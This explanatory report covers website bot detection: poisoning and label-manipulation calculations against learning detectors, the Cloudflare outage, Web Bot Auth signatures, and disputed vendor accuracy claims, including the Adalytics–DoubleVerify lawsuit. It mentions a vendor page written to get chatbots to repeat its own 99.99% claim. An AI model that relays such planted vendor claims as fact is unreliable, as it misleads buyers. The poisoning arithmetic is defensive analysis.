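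Poisoning is sending traffic to change what a detector learns. An office network's training data are hard for outsiders to reach, but a public website's detector often learns from its visitors' traffic, so anyone who visits can add to the training data.

An attacker can gradually raise the alarm level of a detector that compares traffic with a moving baseline. Suppose a site normally receives 20,000 requests per second, the alarm sounds at one and a half times the baseline, and the baseline moves a seventh of the way towards the latest traffic each day. If the attacker keeps traffic just below the alarm level, the baseline rises by about 7% a day. After 18 days the detector accepts 100,000 requests per second, enough to bring down the server in the earlier example. The attacker would have to pay for growing traffic throughout that time instead of for one minute. The operator can prevent this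 by adding a second alarm at a fixed level, say 80,000 requests per second.

Attackers can manipulate labels in a similar way. Suppose a model learns from challenge results, and 10,000 visits share one browser fingerprint, 9,000 of them from bots. If the bots solve 90% of their challenges and the people solve 95%, 9,050 of the visits will be labeled human. The model will learn that visits with this fingerprint are about 91% human, when only 10% are. At the solving prices quoted earlier, the 9,000 attempts would cost the attacker between $4.50 and $45.

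Both examples are calculations, not recorded attacks. They suggest that an operator should keep some labelled traffic from sources that outsiders can't influence, and test each new model on that traffic before relying on it.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Fast updating has risks even when no attacker is involved. In Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, many of its customers' websites were unreachable for about three hours. The cause was a file that tells its bot-detection model which features to use (Cloudflare, 2025).

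Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly. On 18 November, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produces the file. The program that builds the file requested a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to search. It had previously received one entry for each column, but after the change it also received entries from a second set of tables, so the file contained many duplicates.

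The software that handles web traffic reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so either the number of entries must have more than tripled or the figure of 60 must count something else.

The company was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed on the oversized file and returned error pages. The older one stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero. Low scores mean "bot", so customers whose rules blocked low-scoring requests turned away large numbers of real people. Customers on the older version who didn't use the scores in their rules saw no effect.

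Finding the cause took much longer than spreading the file. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff first suspected a DDoS attack, partly because of the recent Aisuru floods. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, but staff did not halt production of new files until 14:24. They then restored an earlier version by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

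The failure also stopped Turnstile, Cloudflare's visitor challenge, from loading. Customers need Turnstile to log in to their control panel, so most couldn't change their settings. Customers who routed visitors around Cloudflare could get their sites back, but without its protection against bots and floods. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that companies review any emergency routing changes they had made that day.

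Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, stop error reports from using up system resources, and review how each part of its traffic software fails. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later.

### How much speed is worth

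The value of a five-minute update depends on how often attackers change disguises. Suppose bots send a million requests a day, and a detector catches 99% of them until they adopt a new disguise, then 55% until the next update.

| Time until the update | Missed per day, one new disguise a day | Missed per day, one new disguise an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 11,500 | 46,700 |
| 30 minutes | 19,200 | 230,000 |
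| 1 hour | 28,300 | 450,000 |

Half an hour of checking adds about 7,600 misses when attackers change once a day and more than 180,000 when they change every hour. Updates at either speed come too late for a flood that lasts a minute, so the detector must recognise it without an update.

Some checks take almost no time, so speed and checking conflict less than the table suggests. A program could have counted the entries in Cloudflare's file, or looked for duplicates, in well under a second. Loading the file on a few servers for one minute would probably have exposed the crash. The software could also have kept using the last working file when it rejected a new one.

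Five minutes is too short to check whether a new set of features flags more honest visitors. A large network receives a million requests quickly, but its operator needs longer to find out which came from people. The operator can update fixed rules within minutes and still test a new model for days, though the model will then lag behind the newest bots.

Operators also have to decide what happens when the detector fails. Blocking all traffic denies service to legitimate users, which is what a DDoS attacker wants, while admitting all traffic gives attackers a reason to make the detector fail. Falling back to the previous version avoids both problems, but its detection is slightly out of date.

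### Bots that sign their requests

Legitimate bots can identify themselves, so a detector doesn't have to recognise them. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for doing this. Declared names and IP addresses don't identify bots reliably, partly because cloud companies reassign addresses among customers.

A bot's operator can sign each request with a private key, which is a secret number, and publish the matching public key in a list at a web address he controls. The website fetches the public key to check the signature, which nobody can forge without the private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies that the signature covers at least the site being visited and carries an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours ahead. If it covers only the site, someone who intercepts it can reuse it there until it expires. Cloudflare doesn't check for reuse,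 so it recommends an expiry of about a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). If the private key is stolen, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the list, and each site keeps accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it next refreshes its copy.

Adoption of Web Bot Auth was partial by late 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign their requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* also announces support. Google signs only some requests from some agents, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks of addresses and names. In August, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* called the protocol "early production" and still niche on the open web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),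 which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took over the protocol's text on 1 September, and its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) is still a draft.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who runs the bot, that the bot is harmless, or that anyone authorised the request. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and a misbehaving operator can drop one address and start again with another.

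Signatures therefore narrow the detection problem but don't solve it. Suppose a site receives 450,000 requests from people, 300,000 from honest bots and 250,000 from disguised ones. If every honest bot signs, the detector can ignore their requests, but it still has to find the 250,000 disguised bot requests among 700,000 unsigned ones. As long as Google signs only some of its traffic, a missing signature doesn't prove that a bot claiming to be Google's is fake. Signed requests also make poor training examples for finding disguised bots, which may behave quite differently.

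One signature may also stand for thousands of people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of an assistant who runs errands for four clients, one of whom uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank can only ban the assistant, which locks out the other three clients. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, November 2026) reports that sites could act on a single account behind a shared agent through a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands in for the account. A site could then block one user without blocking the agent, but this depends on the agent's company assigning the codes honestly.

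### Who decides which bots get in

EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, supports protecting sites from bots that overload them but objects to cryptographic identification. It argues that sites could admit only a preapproved list of bots and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups. Journalists and people who use automated accessibility tools could lose access too. This argument has some support, since Rijo notes that Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bot programme on the same day in July 2025 that it began testing a system for charging crawlers.

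The protocol doesn't require a central list. Any operator can publish a key, and one of the draft's stated constraints is that a bot and a site need no prior relationship. In practice, Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified, and its directory of bots and agents has passed 800 entries. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts the standard as sound but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company both the judge and the point of entry. Sites could block unknown bots before signatures existed, though much less accurately. The protocol makes blocking them easier. Whether small operators lose access depends mostly on what sites and their service providers do with unlisted signatures.

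Privacy is a separate objection. Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox, describes how people who use private windows, VPNs or fingerprinting protection face registration pages, blocks and repeated CAPTCHAs. Bot signatures don't help these people, who have none to offer, and Meunier and Major explicitly leave anonymous authentication out of their protocol.

Mozilla and Cloudflare are working with other browser makers on a different design called PACT, which uses anonymous credentials. Such credentials generally let a visitor prove that an issuer vouches for him without revealing who he is. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* describes the aim as keeping the web anonymous by default. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, stresses Cloudflare's central role, so the gatekeeping objection applies here too. Bot operators would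 also try to collect or buy credentials, as they already buy CAPTCHA solutions. PACT's effectiveness would depend on how many credentials each person could get and the price bot operators would have to pay for one.

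## Vendor accuracy claims and why outsiders cannot check them

Most website owners buy their bot detection, and the vendor's accuracy figure is often the only one they see. Venugopalan and colleagues tested two services, DataDome and BotD, with a honey site. Both had advertised accuracies of at least 99%, but each caught only about half of the bots.

### What the vendors claim now

DataDome has since raised its accuracy figure. Its *Information for AI Assistants*, updated in July 2026, gives 99.99% accuracy and a false positive rate below 0.01%. The company wrote this page for chatbots and asks them to mention both numbers, so a buyer who asks a chatbot to compare products may get the vendor's own claim back. DataDome published the same false positive rate in a sales brief around the time of the test (DataDome, 2023) and again three years later (DataDome, 2026).

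Fingerprint, the company behind BotD, makes more modest claims in its technical documentation. Its *Browser Bot Detection* describes BotD as an open-source library that has fewer features than the paid product and detects only basic automation tools. Fingerprint's *AI Agent Detection* advertises "100% accuracy" in verifying AI agents that sign their requests. Checking a signature against the published key gives a yes-or-no answer, so this figure doesn't measure how well Fingerprint detects bots that don't sign.

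| Product | Claim quoted in the honey-site study | Bots caught on the honey site | Vendor's later description |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DataDome | 99% accuracy, 0.01% false positives | 55.44% | 99.99% accuracy, under 0.01% false positives |
| BotD | 99.5% accuracy | 47.07% | Detects basic automation tools only |

Accuracy depends on the share of traffic that comes from bots, so the vendors' claims can't be compared directly with the field results. A detector that catches 55.44% of bots and wrongly flags 0.01% of people is 99% accurate on a site where about 2.2% of requests come from bots. DataDome's older claim could have been true on a site with few bots.

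The newer claim is much harder to reconcile with that detection rate. Even with no false positives, a detector that missed 44.56% of bots would be 99.99% accurate only if bots sent fewer than about one request in 4,500. DataDome may mean something else by "accuracy", such as precision, the share of flagged requests that come from bots. On a site where half the requests are automated, a detector that catches 55.44% of them and wrongly flags 0.005% of human requests has a precision of 99.99%. DataDome's page doesn't define "accuracy", so the same number could describe a nearly perfect detector or one that misses almost half the bots.

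### The vendors' best reply

DataDome could object that the test is unfair because the honey site had no regular visitors and the bots only loaded a page. A bank or a shop mostly wants to protect its logins and checkouts, where a bot has to do more and reveals more about itself. DataDome also describes a second step, Device Check, for requests its models cannot classify confidently, and a site that recorded only the first verdict would not benefit from it. The traffic is also three years old, and the company has retrained its models many times since.

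These objections are reasonable but limited. DataDome lists advertising fraud among the threats it covers, and the purchased bots were built for that kind of fraud. The result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of seller. DataDome caught about 60% of the bots when the 20 sellers are weighted equally, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The best objection is the age of the data, and only a new test with current bots could settle it.

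Fingerprint's reply is stronger. If BotD detects only basic tools, its results are weak evidence about the paid product. But then the 99.5% figure should have come with the same qualification.

The honey site did not test DataDome's claim about false positives, because its student visitors were there to check the researchers' own rules. A detector that wrongly flagged one human request in 10,000 would still have a 5% chance of flagging none in 30,000, so an outsider would need about 30,000 human requests without a false alarm to be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.01%. Since one person's requests resemble each other, the sample should come from thousands of different people, which is much harder for a university to arrange than recruiting a few hundred students.

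### Why the figures are hard to check

The most basic obstacle is that vendors publish accuracy rates without describing the tests that produced them. DataDome's *No Hidden Trade-Offs* criticises competitors who promise zero false positives. It rightly argues that a vendor must measure false positives and misses together, because anyone can reduce one by ignoring the other. But the page gives a figure only for false positives, with no test set, base rate or share of bots missed, although DataDome advises buyers to ask vendors how they measure misses.

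A vendor also has to decide which requests count as errors, and it often uses its own system to do so. DataDome draws on the results of its silent device checks and on customers' business figures, such as refused logins and abandoned shopping carts. The business figures are independent of the detector, but a cart may be abandoned for many reasons. If a detector wrongly blocked 1,000 of a million human requests, and only 50 of the people blocked complained or passed a later check, the vendor would measure a false positive rate of 0.005% when the true rate was 0.1%. The study of 36 billion requests that took F5's decisions as the truth has the same weakness. Browser Polygraph, another system that Venugopalan and colleagues discuss, relied on fraud labels from a financial organisation. Those labels came from outside the detector, but they can cover only fraud that somebody noticed.

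Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody reports them. A customer who is wrongly blocked from logging in may call the shop, but a shop that doesn't know a scraper has copied its prices can't report the miss. An outsider can usually count misses only among bots they sent themselves.

Even a sound measurement goes out of date. In DataDome's yearly test of other companies' websites, the share that blocked every test bot fell from 8.44% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025. The company attributes the drop largely to changes in its test, in which the newer bots disguised their fingerprints better and used household internet connections. A vendor's detection rate could fall in the same way when real bots improve, and a buyer who reads "99.99%" without a date can't tell which generation of bots the figure describes.

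Customers also run the same product with different settings. Cloudflare's adaptive flood rules, for example, only log suspicious traffic by default. A tester who counts blocked requests would score a site in this logging mode as undefended, even if the detector had recognised every attack request. If the vendor tests with every feature on, the result won't apply to customers who have turned some off.

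Secrecy also makes vendors' claims harder to check. Neither DataDome nor BotD discloses which browser properties it uses, so Venugopalan and colleagues had to watch which browser functions the two services' scripts called on their site. Vendors can argue that disclosure would help bot developers, and Lowd and Meek's analysis partly supports them, since an attacker who knows the features has less searching to do. But this argument applies to features and thresholds, not test results. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from a test's base rate or date. Detection rates for named bot sellers would be more useful, because an attacker could buy from the seller whose bots best evade detection, but testers can publish the rates without the names, as Venugopalan and colleagues did.

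Contracts can also stop outsiders from testing a product or publishing the results. In the best-known dispute, CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects office computers, sued in 2017 to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing results for its product, arguing that NSS Labs had obtained the software in breach of its terms of use. The court declined to block publication. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the results and acknowledged that it had tested the product without properly switching on its preventive features. CrowdStrike's complaint about the settings was therefore justified, but a small university group might have given up before a court considered the case. Buyers of bot detection should check whether their contracts let them publish what they measure.

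### When vendors test each other

Because vendors' figures are hard to check, buyers often rely on tests by competitors. DataDome's *Global Bot Security Report 2025* describes the largest of these tests. The company sent a few requests to each of 16,948 websites with at least five million monthly visitors. It used four kinds of bot and connections in the United States, Canada and France, and counted a bot as detected if the site blocked or challenged it.

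| Test bot | Share of cases in which sites detected it |
|---|---:|
| False claim to be Google's crawler | About 33% |
| Simple command-line script | 21% |
| Imitation of the Chrome browser | 21% |
| Automated browser with a disguised fingerprint | 7% |

DataDome paid for the test and left its own customers out of the sample, so the results can't show whether its product would have done better. Including them would hardly have been a fair test, because the company knows how its test bots work.

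The headline figures also depend heavily on which sites use any protection. About 10,400 sites let every test bot through, and 10,771 had no bot-detection product that DataDome could identify. These two groups probably overlap a great deal. The 21% for simple scripts also suggests that the test measures site owners' choices as well as detectors, because scripts that don't try to look like a browser are among the easiest bots to recognise. Many owners may see no reason to stop a program that reads their front page once.

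DataDome's report is more informative about the 6,177 sites that had a detection product. The vendors are unnamed, but the one with the highest detection rate (42%) specialises in bots, and the one with the lowest (6%) mainly detects fraud. The most widely used product, an add-on from a content delivery network, detected 36%. The ranking is more credible than the percentages if customers of different vendors make similar choices about blocking, but DataDome has not shown that they do.

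Roundtable, which sells bot detection based on how visitors type and move the mouse, tested five products directly, so site owners' choices played less of a role. According to its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, the company ran three kinds of bot through five tasks, such as filling in a registration form or writing a review, ten times each, for a total of 150 bot sessions per product. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's own product had the highest.

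All five tasks required the visitor to interact with the page, which gives a product that analyses behaviour plenty of data. A test with bots like those on the honey site might have produced a different ranking. Ten runs of the same bot on the same task are also likely to turn out alike, so the 150 runs amount to something closer to 15 separate cases.

Roundtable acknowledges that it did not measure false positives, so a program that flagged every visitor would have won with 100%. It ran the bots in their default configurations, without adapting them to any product, and has not released the data. Its competitor hCaptcha shows some visitors a challenge, and Roundtable counted those sessions as detected bots unless the agent solved the challenge. Many agents refused to try, but Roundtable says most could have solved it easily, so it treats hCaptcha's score as an upper limit.

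### Rankings, reviews and trials

DataDome asks chatbots to cite a ranking by Forrester, a research firm that rates business software, as its main independent validation. Forrester ranked DataDome first among bot-management vendors for its current product in the second quarter of 2026. Such rankings generally draw on vendors' answers to questionnaires, product demonstrations and interviews with customers. Buyers can use them to see which product is easier to manage or covers more of their systems. The rankings do not test products against known bots, so a first place does not support a figure of 99.99%.

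Customer reviews can't confirm accuracy claims either. DataDome reports more than 179 reviews on one site, with an average of 4.8 stars out of five. Customers can judge the price, the support and the number of complaints from visitors, but not how many bots got through.

hCaptcha's *Best Bot Detection Vendors* is a competitor's guide that puts its own product first. It nevertheless gives buyers good advice, which is to run every shortlisted product through the same cases, in a mode that only observes, and to trust results from their own traffic over general performance claims. The guide also recommends asking each vendor for the exact configuration that produced a result.

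Such a trial solves the problem of unrepresentative traffic and partly solves the problem of settings, but it doesn't tell the buyer which of his ordinary visitors were bots. If two products disagree about 5,000 visits, he knows that one of them is wrong about each visit, but not which one. He has to add bots of his own, as several of hCaptcha's suggested cases require, such as mass login attempts from many addresses. A large bank can afford to build them, but a small shop probably can't and may have to accept the vendor's test bots.

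### Accredited filters for advertising fraud

Advertising has an outside body that examines detection, the Media Rating Council, a US industry organisation that sets standards for measuring audiences. In 2020 it published standards for detecting invalid traffic, meaning visits that advertisers shouldn't pay for. General invalid traffic includes crawlers and other bots that a filter can recognise from lists of known programs and addresses, while sophisticated invalid traffic tries to pass as human. PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals* quotes the detection company HUMAN Security describing itself as the first to earn the Council's accreditation for protection against sophisticated invalid traffic both before and after an ad is sold.

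An accreditation generally means that auditors have compared a company's procedures with the Council's standard, at the company's expense. This is better evidence than a sales brief because someone outside the company has looked at the system, but it doesn't give the buyer a detection rate against bots that a tester controls. A filter could follow the procedure correctly and still miss a bot that the procedure doesn't anticipate.

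The value of these filters was publicly disputed in March 2025. When someone opens a page, its advertising space is auctioned within a fraction of a second. Verification companies can warn advertisers about a suspected bot before they bid, or check the visit after the ad has appeared and remove it from the bill if it came from a bot. Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising for brands, reported in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* that ads from major brands had been shown to bots that openly identified themselves and operated from known data centres.

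The method gave Adalytics unusually reliable ground truth. According to MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report*, Adalytics examined more than 1,000 terabytes of traffic from 2019 to 2025 and concentrated on three known kinds of bot. One belongs to the HTTP Archive, a public project that records how websites are built, and another to the service URLScan. Their visits leave records of the page's source code, including the code of the ads, and nobody has to guess whether the visitor was human. The test was also easy, because a filter can detect a bot that identifies itself by checking its name against a list. If a filter misses such a bot, the cause is probably a gap in how the filter is installed or used.

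Adalytics could not calculate a failure rate from the examples in its report. DoubleVerify, one of the verification companies the report names, says that its pre-bid service filters out 99% of general invalid traffic. If bots had been offered 100 million ads, a filter that worked exactly as claimed would still have let one million through, so even a large number of examples could be consistent with the claim. To refute it, Adalytics would have needed to know how many ads the filter had blocked, but a blocked ad leaves nothing in a page's source code.

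In its *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*, DoubleVerify called Adalytics's report inaccurate and misleading. Its main objection concerned billing, since it says it removes general invalid traffic from the billable count if the first filter misses it. It also points out that some buying platforms limit what it can block before a bid. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, the Media Rating Council took a similar view, saying that the industry's standard relies on filtering after the ad is served.

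Buyers may have expected more than that standard requires. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* describes a screen on one large buying platform that a buyer read as promising to filter declared bots in real time. Screens from two other platforms contained no such promise, so what advertisers thought they had paid for could depend on which platform they used.

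It remains unclear whether advertisers paid for the bots' visits. Adalytics wrote that logs and invoices "suggested" they had. DoubleVerify says it checked the cited ads it could find in its records. It says it had detected every one after serving and had either removed it from the bill or flagged it for a refund. That would answer the complaint, but the records are DoubleVerify's own, and the advertisers' invoices would be better evidence.

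### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025, claiming false advertising and defamation. On 27 April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case continue. DoubleVerify argues that Adalytics's report falsely implied that DoubleVerify's customers regularly pay for ads shown to bots. The complaint did not call most of the disputed statements literally false, according to Tushnet (2026), *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*. DoubleVerify also alleges that at least 62 of 115 screenshots presented as its customers' ads had no apparent connection to the company.

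At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so the ruling does not decide whether its filters work. He was somewhat sceptical because, although Adalytics had blamed DoubleVerify for ads whose buyers might not have switched on its pre-bid service, DoubleVerify had not claimed that any significant number of its customers don't use it. He let the claims for false advertising, defamation by implication, injurious falsehood and unfair competition proceed, but dismissed a claim of interference with business relations, which DoubleVerify may try to bring again.

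The judge's reasons for letting the false-advertising claim proceed matter to other testers. Adalytics sells a competing service and publishes its research on the website where it advertises, and DoubleVerify alleges that it does so to attract clients. The judge also declined to treat the report as protected scientific opinion, noting that Adalytics had published it on its own site and not in a peer-reviewed journal. Adalytics regards the suit as an attempt to suppress criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. University researchers who sell nothing would be safer. However, a company with the data and the motive to test detectors will often compete with the companies it tests, and now has to consider the cost of a lawsuit.

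Investors have also sued DoubleVerify. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* describes a shareholder complaint alleging that the company overbilled customers for ads served to declared bots. In a separate class action, the lead plaintiffs withdrew their suit in December 2025 but kept the right to refile, according to edgar.tools' *DoubleVerify Holdings, Inc. Commitments Disclosure* (2026). The withdrawal leaves outsiders with little information about how the company's filters performed, which a trial could force it to disclose.

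Outsiders may soon learn less about DoubleVerify, because its shareholders voted in October 2026 to sell it to the owner of Nielsen, which measures television audiences. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale should be complete by the first quarter of 2027 and that DoubleVerify will then stop publishing its accounts. It also reports that most advertisers pay DoubleVerify a fixed fee per thousand ads measured. That fee does not depend on how many bots the company finds.

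The substitutes for an independent test compare as follows.

| Evidence | Who paid | Who chose the traffic | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome's 2025 report | DataDome | DataDome | Whether websites blocked or challenged four test bots |
| Roundtable's benchmark | Roundtable | Roundtable | Share of 150 bot sessions that each product flagged |
| Forrester's ranking | Generally subscribers, and vendors who license the report | Nobody, as there were no test bots | Analysts' opinion of the product |
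| Media Rating Council accreditation | Generally the accredited company | Nobody, as auditors review procedures | Whether procedures meet a standard |
| Adalytics' report | Adalytics, partly through work for advertisers | Adalytics, from the records of declared bots | Ads that reached those bots |

### Regulators

Regulators have done little about advertised detection rates for bots. Between 2016 and 2018, US senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to look into fraud in online advertising, but they focused more on the fraud and the industry's tolerance of it than on the accuracy of particular products.

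In 2025 the FTC brought a case over a similar claim by Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The gap was about as wide as DataDome's on the honey site. The settlement bars Workado from advertising the program's accuracy without reliable evidence. Anyone can test a text detector by pasting in text whose author they know, but a regulator testing a bot detector would first have to decide which bots count as a fair sample and whether "accuracy" meant the detection rate.

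### What a checkable claim would contain

A vendor could answer most of these objections in one paragraph. An invented example might read as follows.

In March 2027, a university laboratory tested a bot-detection product with its default settings. The laboratory bought 400,000 page views from 60 sellers of bot traffic and recruited 5,000 people, who made 40,000 requests. The product flagged 81% of the bot requests and none of the human ones. The laboratory then told the sellers which visits had failed and bought from them again, and the detection rate fell to 62%.

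The vendor's claim includes the source of the traffic, so buyers can judge whether their own problem is similar. It also gives the mixture, here ten bot requests to each human one. The mixture doesn't matter much if the vendor reports the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, because buyers can then calculate the precision for their own base rate.

Buying bot traffic from more sellers would improve the estimate far more than buying more page views from the same ones. If evasion rates varied as much between sellers as they did against DataDome in 2023, a test with 20 sellers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and one with 60 would have a margin of about eight. The results for the five most successful sellers should be reported separately, since a fraudster will look for the best one.

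In the second purchase, unlike in the honey-site study, the sellers know what any bot operator could find out about a site that blocks the operator's bots. A vendor who advertises only the figure from the first purchase should say so.

The tester's independence depends on its contract. The vendor may check the settings beforehand and put them in writing, which would prevent a dispute like the one between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs. The vendor should have no say in the choice of bots or people for the test, and the laboratory should be free to publish whatever it finds. Several vendors could fund the testing in equal shares, or large buyers could pay instead. The vendor could keep its features, thresholds and training data secret throughout.

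The laboratory would have to pay for the test again perhaps twice a year, because each accuracy claim applies to a particular date. A vendor might reasonably object that a test using page views ignores its main business, such as protecting bank login pages. The laboratory could then create its own accounts on a copy of a bank's site and pay for login attempts against those accounts only.
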